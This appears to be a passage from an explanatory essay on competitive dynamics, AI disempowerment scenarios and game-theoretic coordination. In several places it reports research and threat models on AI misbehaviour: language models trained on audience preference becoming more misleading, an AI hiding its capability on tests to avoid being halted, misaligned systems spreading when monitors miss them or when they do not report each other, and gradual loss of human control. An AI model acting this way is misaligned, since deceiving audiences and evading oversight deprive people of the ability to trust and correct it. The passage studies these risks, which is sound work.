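Watchers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population, because the group with more of them grows much faster. If the same two groups simply continued, cheaters would eventually take over both. The watchers' overall gain can last only if new groups keep forming from a few founders, so that some start without cheaters, and if cheaters seldom move between groups.

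Bodies meet these conditions fairly well. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the cells around them, but they normally die with the body, and bodies that suppress cancer leave more descendants. No check this strong limits competition between bodies or between tribes. Hanson (2008) notes that genes can coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination.

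Suppressing competition inside a group may also just make the group a stronger competitor. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Selection favoured the groups whose members lived worse, and no one could have stopped it because nobody could coordinate across continents. Mowshowitz answers that farming eventually made people better off. It did for many people alive now, but the early farmers died thousands of years before those gains arrived.

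A person can also choose between groups deliberately, as the poultry geneticist William Muir did with hens that lived several to a cage. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be picking bullies, which do well by injuring their cage-mates. Muir instead picked whole families according to how their cages performed. The hens still competed for places in the next generation, but a hen could no longer gain one by harming her sisters. Muir reported in 1996 that yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations, and the eggs laid per hen rose from 91 to 237.

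### Who does the selecting?

Customers and voters also help decide which competitors survive, and what they reward depends on what they can see. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

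The next table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained one 55 per cent of the time. The last two columns show how often another language model classified messages as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in points | Misleading before | Misleading after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
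| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. Populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. The last row shows the paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation. Llama's sales pitches became 14 per cent more likely to mislead, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Some of the headline comparisons also combine different models. The paper's summary sets Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

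The gain in sales carried over to people. When El and Zou showed volunteers pairs of pitches, the volunteers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. The rise in misleading content was less robust. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, the models improved at least as much on average. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So in at least some tasks, the models could win over an audience without misleading it more.

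A market can also push rival AI systems towards serving their users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, studied a user who takes advice from several AI systems, none of which has quite the same goals as she does. The main condition for their result is that some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to hers.

Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one company's drugs. Suppose there are two companies, A and B, and half the patients need each company's drug. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one is worth 6. Each company cares about patients' health, but also gains 2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 2 when she prescribes its rival's. The average results per patient are:

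| What the doctor prescribes | Patient | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A's drug | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The right drug each time | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the two systems lead the doctor to prescribe A's drug every time, company B gains 4 by making its system honest. The companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their payoffs is always the patient's payoff. Whenever better advice would help patients, it would also help at least one company, which then has a reason to give it, so bad advice can't be a Nash equilibrium. Collina and colleagues proved that if the weighted average misses the user's goals by at most *ε*, she loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser.

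This version of the result assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best choice. A second version instead has her try all the systems and then use only the one that serves her best. In both, she must know how each system behaves, and the biases must differ. If every drug company gains when the doctor prescribes a drug instead of rest, the average contains that bias too, and competition between the companies won't remove it.

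Collina and colleagues tested how often the main condition might hold by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, then again under 100 reworded instructions. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of judgements reproduced the originals with about half the error of the best single set. In a similar test with films, where the target was people's real average ratings, the best combination cut the error by more than 70 per cent. Simple averaging did worse than the best single set of ratings, so the improvement depended on the weights. These tests measured average error, whereas the condition limits the error for every possible choice. The ethical test also used a language model in place of a person.

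The doctor can choose well because she knows how each adviser affects her patients, but El and Zou's audience saw only the messages. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. A reader who saw only the post couldn't have known it was wrong. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might punish invented facts and so train models to avoid them.

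## Could an economy or a state keep running without benefiting any human?

Customers can push firms to serve them only while they have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. If machines did all the work, firms might earn more by trading with one another than by selling to people. Some researchers think a whole economy could end up competing without benefiting any human, like the invented border guns that kept firing after both peoples had moved away.

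### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told a story about how this might happen. A new kind of software reads a company's accounts and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Firms without it fall behind, so firms in almost every industry adopt it. The most automated firms make deals faster, and they begin to trade with each other. Before long a group of mining, building, power and manufacturing companies, which Critch calls the production web, can make almost anything without buying from outsiders. Another program then takes over the engineering, including improvements to the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have pensioned off all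 their workers.

At this stage people are doing well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. But banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether their company is serving people or just keeping them quiet. The courts are little help, because under competition law a case depends on whether a company harms consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies make less and less for people, and eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

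Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate too, and some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In a much faster version, trading programs begin covering the earth with factories after little more than a year. By then they have given away houses, and have given cars and yachts to homeowners who might have objected.

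All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course, because a company that stopped automating would lose business to one that didn't. Reforming or closing a single company would therefore change little.

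A reviewer commenting under Critch's essay objects that he assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may dislike dealing with machines.

In the production web story, the competition keeps benefiting people until the companies make nothing that people can use. Even after people lose control of the companies, and even if they wish that nobody had built the production web, they would be worse off if the companies stopped, because the companies feed them.

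### Would a company turn against its own owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, thought Critch's story didn't explain why automated companies would act against their shareholders. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Replying to Critch, he argued that a company run by such a system would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would have no reason to use its resources against its shareholders. Competition may force a company to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine who eventually gets the proceeds.

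A company can pay its owners without losing much of its competitive position, because a firm that grows only slightly more slowly than its rivals can keep a large share of its industry for a long time. The payments can also grow quickly. If an automated company grows by 30 per cent a year and pays its owners 1 per cent of its value at the end of each year, the tenth payment is almost ten times the first.

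Critch answered that boards would give up control a little at a time. At first the automated chief executive meets the board members regularly to check that it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to go ahead without meeting, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit the members less well. Every board would like all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and small failures can add up. If each decision has a 99.9 per cent chance of being one the board would have wanted, there is only a 37 per cent chance that the board would have wanted all of the next thousand.

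Christiano considers a system misaligned if it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. Critch would call the same system highly but imperfectly aligned, so part of their disagreement is about the word "aligned". They also disagree about what to do. Christiano would fix the system, while Critch thinks additional researchers would do more good by helping companies and governments bargain with each other.

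Critch's answer explains why owners might get less than they hoped for, but is less convincing about why they would get nothing. If food ran short while the machines still had electricity, a system even roughly aligned with its owners would put some effort into growing food. Critch's outcome requires the small losses of control to keep adding up for a long time, with nobody able to reverse them.

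### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence just because the systems depend on them. If AI took over their work, people would lose this second kind of influence, and the first would probably weaken too.

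People do most of the work in the economy and buy most of what it produces. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have been about 60 per cent for over a century. If AI replaced the workers, people would lose their wages and therefore much of their power as customers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its people, and one that gives a cruel order has to find somebody willing to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

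Ideas, too, have needed people to repeat them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Machines that write and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology alive without followers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and later models were trained on those posts. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

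Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in each system to speed up changes in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Weaker laws and a friendlier public then let it replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need their taxes. If the government also controls what machines may publish, to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read.

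The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute if people and machines bid for the same land and energy. Suppose everyone's income triples, but companies seeking sites for data centres push up the price of farmland tenfold. Though richer by most measures, people can then afford only 30 per cent as much farmland as before.

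No state or economy has ever run without people, so the evidence has to be indirect. The closest existing cases are states funded mainly by oil or other resources. Such a state can do without taxing its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes it more independent of everyone else. These cases are reasonable evidence that governments are less responsive to people whose money they don't need, though the effect may depend on whether democracy was established before the resource income arrived. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

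Resource states are much weaker evidence that a state could benefit nobody, because their rulers, officers and favoured families often do extremely well. These states also still need people to run the ministries and guard the palace, so we can't learn from them what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

### How much must an AI depend on people?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models part of this argument as bargaining between people and a population of AI systems over a fixed amount of resources, such as land and energy. The model gives the AI its own goals but assumes nothing about whether it has feelings.

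The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share *w* of the resources, enough to sustain their work and institutions. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of its full level. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence. When *θ* is 0, the AI can produce nothing without people, and when *θ* is 1, it doesn't need them.

People also need some share *h* of resources to live as well as they did before AI. This share can be small because AI makes resources more productive. If people can produce ten times as much from the same land and energy as they could before AI, *h* is 0.1.

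Now suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces a fraction *θ* of its maximum. If it gives people a share *x* that is enough to sustain their work, it produces 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is below 1 − *θ*. The deal must also give people at least *w*, or their work stops, and more than *h*, or they are no better off than before AI. A deal that leaves both sides better off exists only if

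*θ* < 1 − max(*w*, *h*),

where max means the larger of the two. With *w* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.1, the limit is 0.8. If the AI could produce at most 100, its choices are:

| Independence, *θ* | AI's output alone | AI's output if people get 20% | Human shares that leave both better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 20% to just under 50% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 80 | 20% to just under 25% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | None |
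| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | None |

A 20 per cent share gives people twice what they had before AI. This deal ends abruptly when *θ* reaches 0.8. A 10 per cent share would leave people as well off as before, but the AI gains nothing by offering it because it is too little to keep them working.

The limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that produces a thousand times as much gains a thousand times as much from cooperating, but it also produces a thousand times as much alone.

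Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee that people do well. Suppose resources become only three times as productive, so that *h* is one third, and 5 per cent of the resources is enough to sustain human work. With *θ* at 0.5, a deal that gave people 40 per cent would leave both sides better off. But an AI with all the bargaining power would offer only 5 per cent, which is worth 15 per cent of what people used to have. They would accept if refusing left them with even less. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values and found that a deal good for both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but that people got one from an indifferent AI in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

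People can also bargain by threatening to do damage. If the AI doesn't need them at all, and they need 10 per cent of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of its output. A threat to destroy 15 units is enough if the AI produces 100, but too small if the AI grows to produce 1,000 and people can still destroy only 15.

Once people are neither useful nor threatening to an AI, a deal with it will preserve their earlier standard of living only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. If the AI can always find a use for more resources, the weight needed approaches 100 per cent as the AI becomes more capable. A lower weight is enough if the AI's goals can be fully satisfied, or if resources become more productive for people as fast as for the AI.

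Passing the limit also doesn't necessarily make people poorer than they were before AI. If the AI could get everything it wanted without using what people already have, they could carry on as before. They lose only if the AI takes their land and energy or outbids them for these resources.

### Selection among AI systems

An AI that gives people a share of its resources could lose ground to one that keeps everything, for the same reason that firms with long holidays lost ground to firms that reinvested their profits. Mohseni models two variants of an AI that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If the aligned variant gives people 10 per cent of its resources and the misaligned one gives nothing, the misaligned variant takes over unless it loses more than 10 per cent on average in other ways, such as through a regulator's fine, a developer withdrawing the system or customers leaving.

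Suppose monitors catch the misaligned variant half the time and take 30 per cent of its resources when they do. It then loses 15 per cent on average and keeps 85 per cent, so it dies out. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, it keeps 92.5 per cent on average and spreads.

The result changes if AI systems do the monitoring and misaligned ones never report each other. As misaligned systems spread, fewer honest monitors are left to catch them. With the first set of numbers, misaligned systems die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more.

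Systems that give people more are also harder to protect. If the aligned variant gave people 20 per cent, an average penalty of 15 per cent would no longer be enough to protect it. But Mohseni's result assumes that systems spread according to how much they keep. Today developers decide which systems to copy, and they can choose one that keeps less because customers like it.

### Can owners, customers or workers keep their share?

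Even if people stopped working, they might still own the machines. Robin Hanson has argued that people could then live on income from their property, such as shares, as long as AI systems and people accept the same law.

Whether property rights would protect people depends on who enforces the law. Mohseni argues that if AI systems come to enforce it, people are safe only if those systems care about them or can't break the rules. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical parallel of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, however, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that they can lose everything. A more immediate problem is that property rights don't help people who own nothing.

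An economy's need for buyers doesn't guarantee that it will benefit people, because the buyers can be automated firms. An automated mine could buy robots from an automated factory, which buys steel from an automated steelworks, which buys ore from the mine. If 100 robots can produce 110 in a year, the three firms can grow by 10 per cent a year without selling anything to a human.

Companies now buy machines because their owners expect to benefit from them eventually. An economy that benefits no human would need something else to sustain it, such as an AI system that was trained to maximise growth and that nobody can switch off. The lack of human customers therefore doesn't make such an economy impossible, but the AI systems running it would have to be badly misaligned.

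The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the idea that each task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose an hour of computing can either produce designs worth £100 or translate 20 pages. Using it for translation costs £5 a page in lost designs. A person who translates two pages an hour can therefore earn up to £10 an hour, even though the computer is ten times as fast.

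But even if the argument is right, the wage may be too low to live on. If computing became so plentiful that an extra hour of it produced designs worth only £1, no one would pay the translator more than 10p. Smith himself makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, because using it that way could be more profitable than using it to keep people fed. In Mohseni's terms, people can live as well as before only if they add more to the AI's output than that standard of living requires. If they add 5 per cent and need 10, comparative advantage still gives the AI a reason to trade with them, but they end up worse off.

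Horses are a discouraging precedent. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But people, unlike horses, can own land and vote. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because people care about other people. A human nurse or teacher might stay in demand for that reason, but only while other people can afford to pay them.

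### What if a few people gain?

If AI remains a tool, whoever controls it will presumably benefit. In an example from Mohseni, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. For the other 95 per cent to be better off, the AI must already care about them a good deal when its independence is only 0.5. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the 95 per cent have less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails.

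A group can supply something the AI needs and still gain nothing from it if other identical groups can supply the same thing. The groups undercut each other until none gets more than it would have had without a deal. For the same reason, a company can depend completely on workers and still pay them badly.

So the most likely bad outcome in these models, at least for a while, is extreme inequality. That may be terrible for most people, but the owners of the chip factories would still benefit. For nobody to benefit, the owners would also have to lose control of the factories or stop getting anything from them.

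### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out most of the social conflict. In their scenario, each change makes the next one easier, and few things counteract these changes. Jedlička thinks people who expect to lose their jobs or their independence would organise long before they became powerless. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were.

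He also objects to the idea that the whole world will follow a single path. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has mostly avoided binding rules. AI may therefore spread at different speeds and with different results. The strongest claim would fail if the people of even one country kept living well from their automated industries, because the competition would still benefit them.

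Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police and surveillance to make protest less effective. Countries that protect their people by limiting AI may fall behind those that don't, which could undo the variety Jedlička expects.

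People would also need to know when to act. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by hiding its ability, unless tests usually expose it or hiding has serious drawbacks. This holds even for an AI that cares about people, if it also values continuing to operate. People could then learn very little about an AI's ability from a low test score.

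### Which of these conditions hold today?

Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing. Neither exists yet. People still mine the ore, build and repair the chip factories and maintain the power lines, and they could stop.

Some of the earlier steps have begun. Firms are under pressure to automate, and software already makes many decisions about trading, deliveries and recommendations to customers. Researchers have observed AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend, and have shown that language models can deliberately do badly in tests of their abilities. But the owners of AI companies still receive the profits, and people in the United States mostly work for other people, according to figures for consumer spending and labour.

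Estimates of how likely things are to go further are personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote one from Critch, who in 2024 saw an additional 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI once it matches human abilities, and die out as a result.

Wages may give little warning that an economy is coming to need people less. In a simplified scenario that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as AI begins to take over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are.

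## Why don't the competitors agree to stop?

If every rival would gain from stopping, we need to explain why they don't just make a deal. Economists often start with a legal dispute that Coase (1960) discussed in *The Problem of Social Cost*. A London confectioner had used noisy machinery for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen. The doctor couldn't hear his patients' chests over the noise, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop.

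Suppose the machinery earns the confectioner £300 a year and costs the doctor £200. The confectioner can pay the doctor £250 to put up with it, and both gain. If the court had ruled for the confectioner, the doctor would have offered at most £200 to stop the machinery, the confectioner would have refused, and it would have kept running. If the noise cost the doctor £400, the machinery would stop under either ruling. In both cases, the ruling affects who pays but not whether the machinery runs.

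According to the Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, resources will go to an efficient use whoever starts with the rights, provided that people are rational and transactions cost nothing. Coase himself called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If doing so cost £120 and the gain was only £100, they would not make a deal, and the court's order would stand.

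The doctor and the confectioner also have a court that will enforce their bargain. In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the theorem has no political version because nobody can hold the people in power to their bargains. Suppose a dictator's rule harms his country far more than it benefits him, so the citizens offer him a generous pension to leave. Once he leaves, they can stop paying, and he no longer has an army to force them. He therefore stays, although both sides would gain if the deal were kept. A rising country's promises fail for a similar reason.

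A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports this explanation. Giving players more ways to commit themselves led to better outcomes, even when only some players could use them.

### Enforcing a deal by meeting again

Rivals with no court to enforce a deal can sometimes enforce it themselves if they expect to keep meeting. In a simple example, the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. *δ* is lower if the players are impatient or the game might end before the next round.

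Suppose each player holds back until the other harms it, and from then on harms for ever. A player who breaks the deal gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. The later losses are worth

2(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

This is at least 2 when *δ* is at least one half, so restraint is an equilibrium in that case. The threat is also believable, because harming is the best reply to a rival that will always harm.

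This is a simple case of the folk theorem. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) states the theorem as follows: sufficiently patient players can sustain any individually rational outcome. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. In this game, that guaranteed amount is 1.

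### When the threat stops working

The arrangement fails if both players know which round is the last. Suppose it is round ten. Harm done in that round can't be punished later, so both players will do harm. Since they will do so whatever happened in round nine, they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can still survive for a while if each player suspects that the other doesn't reason this way.

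Restraint is also harder to maintain if a player can hide what it is doing, or if one betrayal might win the whole competition. The table shows how much weight the players must give to the next round to sustain restraint. A player who wins for good gets 5 in every later round and can't be punished.

| Change to the game | Smallest *δ* that sustains restraint |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 |
| The rival notices harm only after five rounds | 0.87 |
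| The rival notices harm only after ten rounds | 0.93 |
| Harming has a 25% chance of winning for good | 0.67 |
| Harming has a 50% chance of winning for good | No *δ* below 1 is enough |

Mistaken accusations can also end cooperation. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, permanent retaliation will end cooperation after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody has cheated. A milder threat may be enough. When *δ* is 0.9, a cheat loses more from two rounds of retaliation than it gained by cheating, and the players can then return to restraint. But milder punishments need patient players, and patience can't fully make up for poor information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that players' patience and the quality of their information together limit how strong their incentives can be.

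Large groups have more trouble keeping such agreements. Suppose 1,000 boats agree to limit their catch, and the only check is an estimate of the total that may be off by 5 per cent. If one boat doubles its catch, the total rises by 0.1 per cent, which is too little to notice. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) showed that when signals reveal this little about any one player, players will act in every round almost as if it were the last. According to *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), cooperation is impossible if monitoring provides too little information per player relative to how fast the players discount the future.

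A large group will probably also include somebody who cheats no matter what the threat is. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of being one, a group of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If the group has threatened that everyone will retaliate against everyone, it will then soon carry out that threat. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* finds that cooperation can last only if the group can punish cheats without hurting everybody else as badly. Traders can refuse to deal with a dishonest merchant, but a country that punishes one polluter by polluting more harms all its neighbours.

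Reputation can help people cooperate when they keep meeting strangers, but only if they can't edit their records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players choose which parts of their record to show. Those who live long enough almost never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although a long future usually makes cooperation easier.

How a possible disaster affects restraint depends on its cause. If there is a 50 per cent chance in every round that something will end the game whatever the players do, a *δ* of 0.9 falls to 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint. If the disaster can happen only when one player harms another, the danger gives the players another reason to hold back, but it also makes retaliating dangerous. A country that answers a nuclear strike may start a larger war that destroys it, and a rival that expects no retaliation has less to fear from striking.

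### Repetition can also make things worse

By the folk theorem, repeated interaction can sustain terrible outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose five households share a valley, and each can light up to two smoky fires every night. Each fire benefits nobody and makes every household worse off by 1 unit, including the one that lights it. If there were only one night, nobody would light any.

Now suppose the valley has a custom that every household lights one fire a night. If any household doesn't, all five must light two the next night, and if any household refuses to do that, all five must light two again the night after. Normally each household loses 5 a night. A household that skips its fire saves 1 tonight but loses an extra 5 tomorrow. A household that refuses to light its two fires on a punishment night saves 2 but loses an extra 5 the following night. If *δ* is at least 0.4, no household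 gains by breaking the custom, so the valley can fill with smoke every night for ever.

Everyone is worse off than if they had never met again, and nobody benefits from the smoke. It is hard to see why anybody would start this custom, and the households could all agree to drop it. But the theorem doesn't show that they will. Patient players can sustain restraint, mutual harm or something worse than either, depending on what they expect of each other.

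### Bargaining with hidden values

A deal can fail even when a court would enforce it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know privately how much an object is worth to them. They proved that no way of bargaining can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if four things are true:

- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some range.
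- The two ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale would be worthwhile.
- Both sides can refuse to take part.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48. They don't trade, although a sale would have been worth 20 to them together. They trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, so about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales don't happen. The lost sales are the less valuable ones, so the two still get 84 per cent of the possible gains on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would do better in this case.

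A mediator can get honest answers, but only at a loss. Suppose the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, and the mediator charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Neither can improve its price by lying, because its own answer affects only whether the sale happens. But each side gains 20, which is the whole gain from the trade, so the mediator loses 20. Over all possible pairs of values, the smallest subsidy that would work averages 16.7. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows that this is also the average gain from trade.

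*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions international agreements as an example of many-sided negotiations. If one country offers to pay another to close a missile base, the owner has a reason to exaggerate the base's value, and the other country has a reason to hide how much it fears the base. They may therefore fail to agree even if a fair price exists, leaving the base and the tension in place.

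The theorem doesn't apply if everybody knows that a deal would help. If the seller's value is never above 50 and the buyer's is never below 50, a price of 50 is always acceptable to both. Private information therefore better explains why rivals fail to make deals whose benefits are in doubt than why they continue races they all know to be ruinous.

### Moving together

In an assurance game, each rival wants to hold back if the other does, so they don't need a court or a threat to make them keep an agreement. They can still both stay armed, because a player who disarms alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. To stop, both have to disarm at about the same time, and each must expect the other to do it.

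A private message may not be enough to coordinate a stop. If A writes to B proposing that both disarm on Monday, A can't be sure the letter arrived. B can confirm it, but then B can't be sure the confirmation arrived, and so on. A public announcement gives them common knowledge, meaning that both know the plan, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, no driver could sensibly have switched early, so the government fixed one hour on one Sunday morning for the whole country and advertised it for months.

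Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, examine what happens if people stay in the equilibrium they have inherited for as long as it remains an equilibrium. In one of their examples, two players each use an old technology or a new one:

| | B uses the old | B uses the new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A uses the old** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A uses the new** | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

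If both players use the old technology, switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 1. A subsidy of 1 for the new technology would raise that to only 2, so both would keep the old one and the policy would appear to have failed. A subsidy of more than 2 would make both switch. The government could then withdraw it, because each player would be getting 5 and would have no reason to switch back. If the government instead promised the same money only to a player who switched alone, both would switch and it would never have to pay.

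Adding an option may change nothing, for the same reason as the small subsidy. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues argue that banning the old option is more reliable, and that replacing it with a specific new one is often better still, since people then know what to switch to. They assume rather than test that people stick with the old equilibrium, and their cases from climate policy and war are illustrations. A ban also requires somebody who can remove the option. A regulator can nearly eliminate a type of financial contract, but a treaty against a weapon leaves every country able to build it, so in this model the treaty works more like a penalty.

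### Promises that bind

In a prisoner's dilemma, an outside enforcer can change the payoffs. If it fines a player more than 2 for harming, that player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If it catches only half of the players who harm, the fine must be more than 4. The enforcer has to see what the players do and be strong enough to collect the fine, and neither is easy when the players are large armies.

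A conditional contract removes the risk of being the only one to sign, because the fine for doing harm applies to each player only if the other signs too. With many players, requiring every signature lets any one of them block the deal or demand a special favour. Requiring only some signatures avoids this, but tempts each player to leave the signing to others.

Computer programs could make promises that depend on each other without an outside enforcer. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit a program that holds back when the other program is identical and otherwise harms the other player, both get 3. A player who submits anything else is harmed and gets at most 1, so restraint is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*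 (2022) traces this program to earlier work by McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls equilibria that depend on identical code very brittle, because two programs that do exactly the same thing will harm each other if one has an extra space in its code. A program could instead hold back only if it can prove that the other will, or it could run the other program to see what it does. Two programs that run each other might never stop, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that sometimes holds back without running the other.

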